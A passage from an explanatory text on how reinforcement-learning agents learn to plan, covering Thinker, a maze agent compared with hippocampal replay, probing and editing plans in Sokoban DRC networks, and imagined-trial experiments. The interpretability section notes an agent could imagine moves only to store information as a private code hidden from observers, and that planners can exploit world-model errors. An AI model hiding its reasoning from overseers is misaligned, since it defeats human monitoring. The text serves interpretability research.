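Imagined steps earn no reward from the game. To keep these extra steps from shrinking later rewards, Chung and colleagues replace the discount factor $\gamma$ with $\gamma^{1/K}$, where $K$ is 20, so that 20 steps together discount a reward by $\gamma$. In their main test game, $\gamma$ is 0.97, so the discount per step is about 0.9985.

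Hanna and Corrado prove that an optimal agent never thinks, but Thinker has no reason to stop because the delay for thinking is compulsory. The agent can still learn to ignore what it imagined.

### Summarising the tree

Chung and colleagues give the agent a short summary of two points in the tree, the root and the state it has just reached. For each point, the summary contains the predicted reward, an estimate of the state's value and the move probabilities of a base policy, which chooses moves without planning. It also contains three figures for each possible next move: the mean return of the imagined paths that begin with it, their maximum return, and the number of visits. In a game with four moves, the whole summary has 69 numbers. The agent could in principle take in all 19 predicted screens, but that would be about 365,000 numbers at the resolution they used.

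The return of a path adds up its predicted rewards and ends with the estimated value of the state where the path stops:

$$g = \hat r_0 + \gamma \hat r_1 + \dots + \gamma^n \hat r_n + \gamma^{n+1}\hat v_n$$

Here $\hat r_k$ is the predicted reward on reaching state $k$ of the path, and $\hat v_n$ is the estimated value of the last state on the path. This value estimates the rewards that would come later, so the agent does not have to imagine the game through to the end.

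Suppose the discount is 0.9 and the agent imagines three lines: left then up, left then down, and right then up. The only predicted reward is 1 for left then up, which pushes a box onto its target. Left then down gets the box stuck. Every point along a line counts as a path of its own, which gives five returns (the values are invented):

| Path | Value of last state | Return |
|---|---|---|
| left | 0.5 | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.450 |
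| left, up | 0.2 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 0.2 = 1.062 |
| left, down | 0 | 0 |
| right | 0.6 | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.540 |
| right, up | 0.7 | 0.81 × 0.7 = 0.567 |

Moving left has a mean return of 0.504, a maximum of 1.062 and two visits. Moving right has a mean of 0.554, a maximum of 0.567 and one visit. (These returns start from the state after the first move. Measured from the root, they all carry one more factor of 0.9, so the best path is worth 0.956.)

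The mean is higher for right, but the maximum is higher for left. The maximum is the better guide if the predictions are accurate, because the agent can avoid the bad continuation. The mean is less sensitive to a single prediction that is far too high. The agent receives both and learns during training how to combine them.

### A world model in two parts

The first part of the world model, the state-reward network, takes the current state and a sequence of moves and predicts future screens, rewards and whether the game will end. The second part, the value-policy network, takes the same input plus the predicted screens. It estimates the value of each future state and supplies the base policy. Both learn from records of real play.

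The base policy learns to imitate the moves the agent makes after planning. Better planning therefore improves the base policy, which gives the agent a better starting point for its next round of planning. This is the policy iteration cycle from the previous section, except that the improvement step is itself learned.

The usual way to train a network to predict screens is to compare each predicted pixel with the real one. Chung and colleagues found that this could go badly wrong in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle. The predicted screens looked good but had no ball in them, because the ball takes up only a few pixels. They therefore use a feature loss:

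$$\lVert f(\hat s) - f(s) \rVert^2$$

Here $\hat s$ is the predicted screen, $s$ is the real one, and $f$ is the encoder of the value-policy network, which turns a screen into the features used to estimate values and moves. An error about the ball changes those features a lot, so it now adds a lot to the loss. The encoder stays fixed while the state-reward network trains on this loss, because otherwise training could lower the loss by making the encoder produce the same features for every screen.

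### Results in Sokoban and Atari

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck for good, which makes planning ahead important. After 50 million frames of play, Thinker solved 94.5% of levels, while the same learning algorithm without the imagined steps solved 56.7%. MuZero, which combines a learned world model with Monte Carlo tree search, solved 21%. The closest competitor, a recurrent network that plans in its own activations, solved 93%.

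These figures compare agents with equal amounts of real play, not equal computing. On the same machine, a Sokoban run took about one day for the plain algorithm, two for the recurrent network and seven for Thinker. A version of Thinker with a simpler policy network performed as well in three days.

Chung and colleagues also tested Thinker on 57 Atari video games, using a scale on which 0% is random play and 100% is a human player. After 200 million frames, its median score was 261%, against 102% for the plain algorithm. Without planning before each move, Thinker's learned base policy scored 160%, still well above the plain algorithm, and planning added the other 101 points. An earlier agent called LASER had scored higher than Thinker, at 431%.

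The gains varied greatly between games. In Chopper Command, a shooting game, Thinker scored about 844,000 and the plain algorithm about 1,000. Chung and colleagues suggest that predicting the paths of fast-moving objects is especially useful in such games. But in Alien, Thinker scored 230 and the plain algorithm almost 13,900. The researchers tuned their settings only on Sokoban and ran most Atari games just once, so individual scores are less reliable than the median.

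### What the agent needs in order to learn to plan

Chung and colleagues retrained the agent on Sokoban with various parts changed. It performed as well with ten steps per move as with 20, and it beat the plain algorithm even with two steps, which allow only one imagined move. Monte Carlo tree search with the trained agent's world model needed 1,280 simulations per move to perform as well as the agent did with 20 steps.

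When the agent had only one step, it imagined nothing but still received the summary, and it did worse than the plain algorithm. The researchers suspected that it relied too heavily on the ready-made value estimate and failed to learn about the state of the game. Randomly hiding the summary 20% of the time restored its performance, which supports this explanation.

The agent also needs a way to keep track of its earlier rollouts. It failed to learn to plan when the researchers removed both its own memory and the summaries of returns and visits. Without the summaries alone, it learned more slowly and ended up slightly worse, while removing only the memory left its performance about the same. The researchers expect that longer training could make the hand-designed summaries unnecessary.

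Without the base policy and its value estimates, the agent didn't learn at all. In another experiment, Chung and colleagues gave the agent a perfect simulator but a poor base policy that could not improve. The agent did better with more imagined steps, up to the 40 they tried, but it never solved 30% of levels. This fits Hanna and Corrado's argument that thinking needs useful behaviour to draw on. Thinker starts with no useful behaviour, but it can learn a good base policy while it learns to plan.

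In most experiments, the researchers used a planning reward as well as the game's own reward. The agent received it whenever an imagined move raised the best return found so far, and the researchers reduced it to zero during training. They kept the two rewards separate because an agent could otherwise collect planning rewards by standing still and imagining good plans. Removing the planning reward made little difference, so the game's reward alone is enough to train the imagined moves. The agent also seemed to plan in much the same way without it.

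### How the trained agent plans

Trained Thinker agents usually follow a line for several moves, until it turns out badly or they reach the depth limit, whereas Monte Carlo tree search returns to the root after each new position. The agents often reset to the root after imagining an irreversible mistake, such as pushing a box into a corner. Across 20,000 sampled decisions, they were more likely to reset when the current line looked worse than the value estimate at the root.

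In one Sokoban position, the agent imagined four rollouts that pushed different boxes towards the targets. The third had a high predicted return, and the agent followed it for its next five real moves.

The agents tended to choose moves with many visits and high returns. The maximum return predicted their choices best of the three summary figures. Monte Carlo tree search usually picks the most-visited move, but in the researchers' comparison only about half of the most-visited moves it chose also had the highest return.

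### What an observer can read in a plan

Chung and colleagues list interpretability among Thinker's advantages because people can look at the plan before the agent carries it out. Much of the plan is readable because the designers fixed its format. Every imagined move is a command in the game, each reset marks the end of one line of play and the start of another, and rewards, values and visit counts have set definitions. The predicted screens are recognisable pictures, although the feature loss never compares pixels directly. The researchers credit this to the type of encoder they used, which preserves the positions of objects on the screen.

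But the policy network receives the summary and the world model's hidden activations instead of those pictures, and the activations could contain information the pictures don't show. The agent also has its own memory, with direct access to the last 40 steps, and nobody designed what it stores there. Chung and colleagues leave open how the agent uses the hidden activations to choose its moves.

The agent may imagine a move it doesn't intend to make. Training reinforces imagined moves for helping with the real moves that follow, so the agent may imagine one only to check for danger. In Breakout, it sometimes imagined missing the ball and then hit it in the real game. An observer who assumed that the agent intended to carry out every rollout would often be wrong. Training also doesn't stop the agent from imagining a move merely to record something in its memory, which would make that move part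 of a private code.

There is good but general evidence that Thinker's plans affect its behaviour. When Chung and colleagues replaced the imagined moves with random ones, Thinker's performance fell sharply, so the choice of imagined moves matters for playing well. But we can't tell from this result whether editing a particular plan would change the next move. Later experiments on forecasting Thinker's moves test more directly how much an observer can learn from its plans.

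### Choosing when to imagine

Thinker imagines 19 moves even when the right move is obvious. In *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024) trained an agent that chooses when to imagine. The agent has to find a hidden goal in a 4×4 grid maze and then return to it as often as possible from random starting points. The maze's walls and goal change every 20 seconds.

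At each step, the agent either makes a real move, which takes 400 milliseconds, or performs a rollout of up to eight imagined moves, which takes 120 milliseconds. Its policy chooses the imagined moves, and a learned world model predicts where they lead and whether they reach the goal. The agent's network then receives the list of imagined moves and a yes-or-no signal for whether they reached the goal. A rollout uses time the agent could spend on real moves, so it is worthwhile only if it saves at least about a third of a move.

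The agent imagined what its current policy would do and learned when that was useful. Training did not directly reward it for producing informative rollouts.

After training, rollouts made up about 30% of the agent's steps. The agent used them more often early in training, and smaller networks tended to use them more than larger ones. Both findings fit the previous section's account of when thinking fades and when it lasts.

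Jensen and colleagues then forced the agent to perform more rollouts before setting off. The more it performed, up to at least 15, the fewer moves it needed to reach the goal. The effect was much weaker when they let the network run for the same number of steps but withheld the rollouts' results. Performance also fell when they prevented rollouts or moved them to random times.

They also drew a successful and an unsuccessful rollout from the same maze, position and network activations. The agent became more likely to make the first imagined move after the successful rollout and less likely after the unsuccessful one. Because the two cases differed only in the rollout, this is strong evidence that the agent's choice of move causally depends on it.

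### Thinking times and replay in the brain

Jensen and colleagues had 94 people play the same maze game. They estimated thinking time separately from the time each person needed to see the maze and press a key. People thought longer before the first move of a trial and when they were far from the goal, and the agent performed more rollouts in the same situations.

The correlation between human thinking time and the agent's probability of imagining was 0.19, which is well above chance but fairly weak. Distance to the goal alone correlated more strongly with thinking time, at 0.27. After the researchers controlled for distance, a correlation of 0.07 remained, so the model captures a little about human thinking beyond the effect of distance.

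They also reanalysed recordings from rats in a changing maze. When a rat pauses, cells in its hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, sometimes fire in a sequence that traces a path through the maze. These sequences, called replays, avoided walls and passed through the goal more often than chance would predict. The rat's next move also matched a replay's first step more often if the replay reached the goal. This difference was not statistically significant when the rat did not know where the goal was.

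If each replay improves the rat's plan, later replays in the same pause should be more successful than the first. The third was clearly more successful (p = 0.009), but the evidence for the second was borderline (p = 0.068). However, a rat might stop replaying once it has found a good route, which could produce the same pattern. The researchers could not force replays on the rats as they had forced rollouts on the agent, so the causal claim about brains remains a hypothesis. In *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023) found related evidence that people's replay of possible future paths before a choice was stronger when planning was more useful.

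### The costs and errors of imagined planning

Explicit imagination takes a lot of computation. Fifty million real moves with 19 imagined moves each would come to 950 million imagined moves, although Thinker can reuse predictions for positions it visits more than once before making a real move.

Thinker also plans only in single game commands. In Q\*bert, a jump to another square takes at least five commands, so a five-step plan covers only one meaningful move. Thinker's world model predicts just one outcome for each command, which Chung and colleagues warn may not work well in games of chance.

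*World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), lists compounding prediction errors among the field's persistent challenges. Planning can make the problem worse, because a planner searching for good results may choose actions that look good only because the model is wrong. Chung and colleagues argue that training imagined moves on real reward prevents this. A plan that succeeds only in imagination brings no reward in the game, so the agent learns not to rely on it. This protection probably weakens in situations unlike those in training, where the agent hasn't learned which predictions to distrust.

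*Knowing When to Stop Thinking* (2026) examines a planner without this kind of training. The planner repeatedly refines candidate actions in a fixed world model, and planning for too long can lead it to actions that exploit the model's errors. Rules that stop planning when the plan is no longer improving reduced computation in some cases. In others, the planner exploited model errors and every stopping signal the researchers tried failed, because the model's own score can keep rising while the plan actually gets worse.

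An agent can also vary how far ahead it looks. In one version of *Imagine-then-Plan* (2026), the agent chooses how many steps to imagine, if any, based on its instructions and current situation. It then checks the imagined future for problems rather than directly carrying out the first imagined action.

The agent in *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026), whose tests include Sokoban, can also try alternatives and return to earlier plans. It learns this through supervised fine-tuning on worked examples that demonstrate how to imagine, so it doesn't have to discover a way of planning from reward alone, which Thinker can do.

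## Planning inside a recurrent network: the Sokoban agents

The Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) is the recurrent network that solved 93% of Sokoban levels, just behind Thinker. It has no world model and takes no thought actions, and reinforcement learning trained it only to choose good moves. Researchers have nevertheless found plans in the activations of DRC networks, and altering those plans changed the agent's route. DRC networks can therefore be used to test whether an observer can read a workspace whose format nobody designed.

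### Three internal steps per move

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) built DRC from standard parts. The main one is the ConvLSTM, a recurrent network whose memory has the same layout as the board. Each layer keeps 32 numbers for each square and updates them using the numbers on that square and its eight neighbours, with the same weights at every position.

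Most later research examines DRC(3,3), which stacks three of these layers and runs the stack three times before each move. Each run is called a tick. Information therefore passes through nine layers of computation before the agent acts. The memory carries over to the next move, so the network can continue a computation from earlier moves. Another connection gives every square a summary of the whole board.

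The number of ticks is fixed, so the agent doesn't choose whether to think. It also has no separate board on which an observer could watch it plan.

### Inferring planning from behaviour

Many definitions of planning require an agent to look ahead using a model of its environment. Guez and colleagues objected that this would exclude a network that had learned to imitate such a planner almost perfectly. They judged planning by its effects instead, and looked for three of them:

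- **Generalisation.** Sokoban has far too many layouts to memorise. After a billion steps of training, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of new levels, compared with 96% for a large network without recurrence and 84% for the imagination-augmented agent, which has a world model. It had trained on levels with four boxes, but its success rate fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven.
- **Learning from little data.** When the researchers trained on only 10,000 levels, DRC(3,3) did 6.5% worse on new levels than on familiar ones. The gap for a smaller version, with one layer and one tick, was 33.5%.
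- **Use of extra time.** The researchers made trained agents stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The agents saw nothing new, but they solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. A simpler recurrent network, without the board-shaped memory, did not improve.

The gain from extra time is the strongest evidence of the three, because a network that had only memorised good responses to positions should not improve with more time. But the gain doesn't show what the network does with that time, since learned rules of thumb that take several steps to settle might also produce it.

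### Probing for a plan

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked inside a DRC(3,3) agent that solved 97.3% of new levels. They say that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions.

They began by guessing what a plan might consist of. A Sokoban move affects only nearby squares, so they expected the network to store its plan square by square, using two concepts:

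- Box push direction is the direction in which a box will next leave the square.
- Agent approach direction is the direction from which the agent will next step onto it.

Both concepts have five possible labels: up, down, left, right and never. The researchers recorded complete games and used what happened later to label every square at every step. They then trained probes to predict the labels from the network's activations at that step. A linear probe gives each label $k$ a score

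$$l_k = w_k \cdot g$$

where $g$ is the list of 32 activations for the square and $w_k$ is a list of 32 learned weights. The label with the highest score is the prediction.

If a probe can compute the answer from the layout of the board, we learn nothing about the network from its success. Bush and colleagues therefore kept their probes very small and trained matching ones on the raw board for comparison. The table gives F1 scores averaged over the five labels, using the network's second layer. F1 combines how often a predicted label is right with the share of true cases the probe finds, and a perfect score is 1.

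| Input to the probe | Agent approach direction | Box push direction |
|---|---|---|
| Activations for one square | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Raw board, one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Activations for a 3×3 patch | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Raw board, 3×3 patch | 0.46 | 0.52 |

Including the neighbouring squares helps a lot with the raw board but hardly at all with the activations, apparently because the network has already gathered the relevant information at each square.

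Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network instead stores a list of its next ten moves. Probes for this list did only slightly better than probes on the raw board, even though they took the whole layer as input and had 64 times as many weights. The researchers concluded that the agent doesn't plan this way.

### How the plan forms and changes

If we run the probes after every tick and draw the predicted directions as arrows on the board, we can watch the plan grow. Bush and colleagues saw chains of arrows extend forward from boxes and backward from targets until they joined, often with several chains growing at once. This resembles bidirectional search, which explores from the start and the goal at the same time.

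The arrows also changed when a plan had a flaw. In one level, the first plan took a short route, pushing a box down a corridor to the nearest target. But the box would have shut the agent out of the corridor, leaving it unable to finish the push or reach another box. Over the following ticks, the arrows switched to a longer route that worked. When the agent was held still for five steps, the plan predicted its later moves more and more accurately over the 15 extra ticks.

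The researchers describe their evidence that the network evaluates its plans as qualitative. It comes mostly from examples like the corridor, in levels they built for the purpose. They also found that the plan became readable at about the same stage of training as the agent began to benefit from extra time. This timing fits their account, but many abilities improve together early in training.

### Changing the agent's route

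A probe can also find information that the network holds but never uses. To rule this out, Bush and colleagues edited the plan and watched what the agent did. They took the weights the probe had learned for a label and added them to the activations at the chosen square:

$$g' = g + w_k$$

The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent had a short and a long route, and another 200 in which a box did. The agent normally took the short route. They wrote "never" on the squares of the short route and an arrow at the start of the long one, and counted a success only if the agent then solved the level using the long route. For comparison, they repeated the edits using random weights of similar size.

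| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe weights | Agent's route, random weights | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits worked surprisingly often in some cases, and their results varied widely, perhaps because almost any disturbance along the short route can divert the agent. But edits using the probe weights worked much better in nearly every comparison, and probes run after the edit showed that the plan itself had changed to the long route.

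Edits could also make the agent play better. In another 200 levels, the obvious first push blocked a corridor and made the level unsolvable. The agent solved most of these levels with extra time but none without it. Writing the correct arrow into its plan let it solve levels without the extra time. This is good evidence that extra time helps by improving the plan.

### A harder test of the same idea

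In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran similar tests on their own DRC(3,3) agent, using standard levels from the hardest set. Their probe for box directions had an F1 score of 0.86 and could predict more than 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead.

Editing the plan was harder here. Adding a fixed set of weights was not precise enough, so they made the smallest change that would raise the probe's score for a label to a chosen level $\alpha$:

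$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p\rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - h\cdot p)$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations and $p$ is the list of the probe's weights for the label. If the score is already high enough, nothing changes. They also set the scores of the competing labels to zero.

Edits to a box's direction had the intended effect 49% of the time. Many of the failures called for pushes that would have got the box stuck, which the agent tended not to make. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked, the figure rose to 82.5%. Edits to the agent's own direction worked only 7% of the time, or 21% if any of the three directions counted. The plan for the boxes therefore strongly affects behaviour even in difficult levels, but editing the agent's path did not give the near-perfect control seen in Bush and colleagues' levels.

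The effect of the edits also faded. When the researchers stopped pushing the agent towards a poor plan, it usually formed a better one and followed it. A single edit to one square leaves the activations for the rest of the board in place, and those still favour the original solution.

### Walking in circles to gain time

This agent sometimes walks in a small circle without touching a box, even though each step reduces its reward by 0.1. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that training encourages this because it gives the network more ticks of computation before an irreversible push.

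They collected 13,702 of these circles on medium-difficulty levels, and most began within the first five steps. On the hard levels, the plan was worse than usual when a circle began, with an F1 score of 0.51 compared with 0.68 at matched times. The score then rose by 0.0096 per step, compared with 0.0060 on other steps. These figures alone are weak evidence, since a poor plan has more room to improve.

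The experiments that changed the agent's circumstances are more convincing:

- Forcing the agent to stand still for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles.
- When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of steps standing still, the agent then made the same moves for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. In those cases, it had needed the time and not the walk.
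- They trained new agents that could choose to stand still. The lower the penalty for doing so, the more often the agents stood still instead of circling, while the total time spent on both stayed roughly constant.

Together, these results are good evidence that most circles give the agent more time to compute. The researchers acknowledge that the remaining 25% of early circles may be accidents. However, all three experiments supply computing time in another form. Preventing the agent from circling, without giving it extra time to compensate, would measure how much circling contributes to solving levels.

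The circles also show how an agent can use ordinary moves to think when its designers provide no thought actions. Each step in a circle is an environment action, but its benefit comes from the extra computation it allows in the workspace. The habit can persist after training because DRC's nine layers of computation per move are sometimes too few to find the right push. Hanna and Corrado's proof does not include this limit.

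### The mechanism that extends and prunes a path

Probes show that a plan exists but not how the network builds it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) went through the network's 96 channels by hand. Each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square, and a channel is one of those numbers mapped across the whole board. They found 20 channels that each record future box moves in a single direction. A high value in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. Another 10 channels do the same for the agent, and 29 combine several directions. They call all 59 of these "path channels".

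Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier moves lowered the agent's success rate by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, and erasing a random 37 of the path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference.

The researchers then examined the weights that connect these maps, and described how the network constructs a route:

1. **Starting.** Weights that respond to boxes, targets and the agent switch on a few squares of path next to each of them.
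2. **Extending.** Other weights copy the activation one square further along. If a box will go right from one square, the "right" map gains activation on the next. One set of weights works forward from the box and another works backward from the target. A weaker set copies activation between maps to make a turn, so paths tend to go straight until something blocks them.
3. **Stopping.** Walls and targets add negative values, which cancel the activation that would otherwise spill past them.
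4. **Pruning.** The weights that extend a path also spread negative values. When a path hits a wall, the negative value travels back along it and weakens it square by square, until another branch takes over.
5. **Choosing.** Where two directions compete on one square, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one survives.

Extending a path in this way performs part of the function of a world model, because the weights encode where a box will be after each push, although nobody trained the network to make such predictions.

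In a large test level, a path growing backward from the target went straight on at a junction and hit a dead end. The negative value from the wall spread back to the junction, and the path grew along the other branch until it met the one coming from the box. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the values at the wall to be positive, this pruning stopped and the network planned a route straight through the wall. Across 512 levels, the same kind of edit prevented a path from weakening in 85% of cases for channels that store distant moves, but in only 49% for channels that store imminent moves, probably because negative values have other uses in those channels.

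The account also helped the researchers fix a failure on larger boards. The agent had trained on 10×10 boards and failed on simple zigzag corridors once the board reached 16×16. The researchers saw that activation faded as a path got longer, so they multiplied the weights that update the memory by 1.2. The agent could then solve zigzags on boards up to 25×25. Larger multipliers could make the activations chaotic.

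### Does the network compare plans?

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues distinguished having a plan from searching, which they defined as generating several plans, predicting their outcomes and choosing the best. They found no record of how good each plan was, and concluded with low confidence that DRC doesn't search.

In the later account, competing routes do exist side by side for a few ticks, and the network selects between them by the strength of their activation. Taufeeque and colleagues compare this strength to an estimate of value, and they present the network as a mesa-optimizer, a system that has learned to pursue a goal through internal reasoning.

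But the activation in the path channels doesn't record a route's length, even though each step reduces the reward and a shorter route therefore earns more. Short routes usually win because they connect sooner. When the researchers planted two unfinished routes of 13 and 7 squares in the network's memory, each two squares from completion, the network chose the longer one. Its planning therefore counts as search if a race between routes is a form of comparison, but not if search requires predicting how good each outcome would be.

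### What the probes missed

The DRC experiments establish that training on reward alone can produce a workspace that holds a plan, and that the plan helps cause the agent's behaviour. They also show how much the findings from such a workspace depend on what researchers look for. Bush and colleagues had to guess which concepts the network represents, and they assumed that it stores them square by square in a form that a weighted sum can detect. These were good guesses for Sokoban, where the board and the memory have the same shape, but Bush and colleagues warn that other agents may not store information by location.

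The box concept was a good guess, but it covers only the next push from each square. If two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, the network keeps the second push in a separate long-term channel until the first is over. A probe for the next push has no label for that second push. Reading one direction per square also hides moments when two routes are active at once.

Taufeeque and colleagues go further and argue that probes find a predictive representation, not a causal one, because probes also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. Their results support this for the agent's moves, where editing the path channels succeeded 53% of the time and editing through a probe succeeded 21% of the time. For box moves, the success rates were 86% and 82.5%, a difference within the margin of error, so combining a probe with an intervention had already found most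 of the causally relevant representation there.

Reading the channels directly took a great deal of work, even for a network that has 1.29 million parameters and plays one game. The detailed account came six years after the architecture and followed two probing studies by overlapping teams. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the language models that Hanna and Corrado tested on addition, is more than 5,000 times larger, and reasoning hidden in its activations can't be matched to squares on a board. Some of the work should carry over to networks similar to the Sokoban agent's, since four more DRC agents trained from different starting points developed the same kinds of channels and connections. But 21 of the original network's 96 channels still have no label, and the researchers can't explain how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another, or why moving the agent by a single square sometimes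 changes the whole plan.

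## Two tests of whether imagined plans guide behaviour

Thinker's imagined moves are easier to read than DRC's activations, but a readable plan may still have little to do with what the agent does next. Researchers can check this by changing what an agent imagines and seeing whether it acts differently, or by forecasting its actions from its plans. In *Thinking agents for zero-shot generalization to qualitatively novel tasks*, Miconi, McKee and colleagues (2025) changed the rewards in an agent's imagined trials, and the agent made different choices in the real trial. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) forecast the actions of four agents. Plans made in a world model were far more useful for this than the activations of agents without one.

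### Three imagined trials and a real one

Miconi and colleagues belong to Obelisk, a neuroscience-inspired research team at the Astera Institute. Astera's *AGI Program* lists the origin of higher-level planning as one of the team's research questions.

The agent moves around a small grid. Zombies chase it, and it loses reward when they touch it. "Angels" wander at random and kill any zombie they touch. The agent gains reward whenever a zombie dies, regardless of what killed it. It can also pick up a digging block and use it once, either to kill one creature or to break through one soft wall.

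Each episode has four trials of 30 steps, all starting from the same position. In the first three, which are imagined, the agent chooses its moves and a world model predicts what happens. The agent is a recurrent network whose memory carries over between trials, so it can use what it learned from them in the fourth, which is real. Its inputs include the reward from the previous step, whether real or imagined, and a signal indicating whether the current trial is real or imagined. Unlike Thinker, the agent receives no ready-made summary of its earlier attempts, so it has to learn what to remember.

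Only reward from the real trial trains the agent. This is an outcome reward, which depends on the result and not on the thinking that led to it. The agent is therefore not penalised when zombies catch it in an imagined trial, and imagined success earns reward only if it helps in the real trial.

### Selecting tasks by how much thinking helps

An agent trained this way could still ignore its imagined trials and rely on habit. To discourage this, Miconi and colleagues favoured training tasks on which thinking seemed to help. They began with 1,000 episodes on ten hand-designed tasks. They then periodically generated 100 random tasks, ran each one 50 times, and scored it by the reward in the last trial minus the reward in the first. A task that brought a reward of 1 in the first trial and 5 in the last would score 4, while one that brought 6 in both would score 0, even though the agent earned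 more on it. The full formula also favours gains that are consistent across the 50 runs. The best new tasks replaced the lowest-scoring tenth of the training set.

The test task had to be unfamiliar but still solvable by thinking. The agent starts in the open with four zombies and a single digging block. Nearby are two closed rooms with soft doors, one holding a cow and the other holding angels. The best plan is to use the block on the angels' door, so that the angels come out and kill the zombies. Each dead zombie brings a reward of 2, for a total of 8. If the agent uses the block to kill one zombie, it has no defence against the other three.

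No training task contained zombies, angels and digging blocks together, though any two of them could appear. The agent could learn that angels kill zombies and that blocks open doors, but it could never practise letting angels out to kill zombies. The researchers also withheld this combination from the world model.

In its first imagined trial on the test task, the trained agent rarely opened the angels' door, but over the later trials it came to favour opening it. However, its average reward levelled off well below 8, so it often failed to get the full benefit of the plan.

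### Changing the imagined reward

The researchers then altered a single reward for the trained agent, the one it received when an angel killed a zombie, and only during the imagined trials.

| Imagined reward for each zombie killed by an angel | Imagined total if angels kill all four | How often the agent opened the angels' door in the real trial |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (normal) | 8 | 86% |
| 0 | 0 | 61% |
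| −4 | −16 | 25% |

The network and the real task were the same each time, so the imagined rewards must have caused the difference. Of every 86 times the agent normally opened the door, at least 61 depended on the imagined reward being better than −4.

Making the angels' kills less rewarding in imagination made the agent less likely to release the angels in reality, as we would expect if it used the imagined reward as a reward. The earlier experiment that replaced Thinker's imagined moves with random ones couldn't show this, because random moves might just have deprived the agent of useful information.

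Opening the door could still be sensible even when the kills bring no reward, because the angels get rid of zombies that would otherwise hurt the agent. The 61% in the middle row therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the agent mostly ignored its imagined trials.

The 25% in the last row is harder to explain, and there are at least three possibilities:

- **Habit.** During training, a dead zombie always brought a reward. The agent's weights may contain a preference for releasing angels that three bad imagined trials can't fully overcome.
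- **Missing information.** The agent receives the penalty only if it imagines an angel killing a zombie. In some runs it may never have opened the door in imagination, or the angels may not have met a zombie within 30 steps.
- **Chance.** There are only a few things to do with a digging block, so an agent with no strong preference would sometimes use it on the angels' door.

We could separate the first two explanations by looking only at runs in which the agent had imagined the penalty. If it still opened the door a quarter of the time in those runs, habit or chance would be the better explanation. Without that analysis, we shouldn't treat 25% as the share of the agent's behaviour that thinking cannot influence.

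The experiment also measures the combined effect of all three imagined trials. A penalty in the first trial could change what the agent tried in the second and third, which could in turn affect its real choice. Jensen and colleagues' comparison of successful and failed rollouts isolates the effect of a single imagined rollout more cleanly.

### An imagined trial need not state an intention

During the early training on hand-designed tasks, the agent's reward on the test task rose in both the first imagined trial and the real trial. After that, reward kept rising in the real trial but fell in the first imagined trial. If the agent used its imagined trials to rehearse what it intended to do, we would expect reward in both to rise together.

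A likely explanation is that the agent learned to use the first trial for exploration. Research on meta-reinforcement learning, which trains agents to adapt quickly to new tasks, had already produced a similar arrangement with real practice attempts. Stadie, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, gave an agent three practice attempts at each task and left their rewards out of the training calculation:

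$$R_i = \sum_{j=i}^{T}\gamma^j r_j \chi_j$$

Here $R_i$ is the return that training assigns to step $i$, and $r_j$ is the reward at step $j$. The factor $\chi_j$ is 0 during practice and 1 during a scored attempt. The agent still observes the practice rewards, but training reinforces practice moves only for what they contribute to the scored attempts.

Stadie and colleagues tested this in a gridworld where the colours and effects of the tiles changed from level to level. An agent trained on reward from every attempt tended to find one goal square and then stop exploring. The agent with unscored practice had the best final results. But ignoring some of the rewards leaves the agent with less feedback to learn from, as *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out.

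Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, explain how scoring every attempt can stop an agent from learning to explore. Suppose an agent can choose among several slot machines and knows that the first pays more than average but less than the best one. Trying the others lowers its reward at first. Exploring increases its total reward only if it reliably returns to the best machine after finding it, which an untrained agent doesn't do. Training therefore discourages exploration before the agent has learned how to benefit from it.

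Norman and Clune avoid this by training two policies. One explores, and the other tries to earn as much as possible in a single attempt. The exploring policy is trained only on how well its partner does afterwards. On the slot machines, the pair earned an average total of 127.7, compared with 56.1 for a standard method trained on total reward. The exploring policy's actions show what information the agent is gathering, and its partner may then act quite differently. The Obelisk agent does both jobs with one network, which can switch between them using the input that marks a trial as imagined or real.

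*Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* (Chen, Callaway and colleagues, 2026) describes thoughts as internal "experiments" that provide information for a decision. In one task, a network chose between two or three snacks. Before choosing, it could attend to a snack, for a small penalty, and receive a noisy estimate of its value. The trained network tended to attend to snacks whose value was still uncertain and, when there were three, attended less and less to the worst. It kept checking both the best and second-best snacks, because new information about either could change its choice.

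We can infer an agent's intention from an imagined action only if we also know how that action turned out in the agent's imagination and how the agent responds to such results. In the maze experiment by Jensen and colleagues, a failed rollout made the agent less likely to take the imagined first step. More rollouts also made the agent more certain of its choice of move, so its later rollouts should predict its next move better than its earlier ones.

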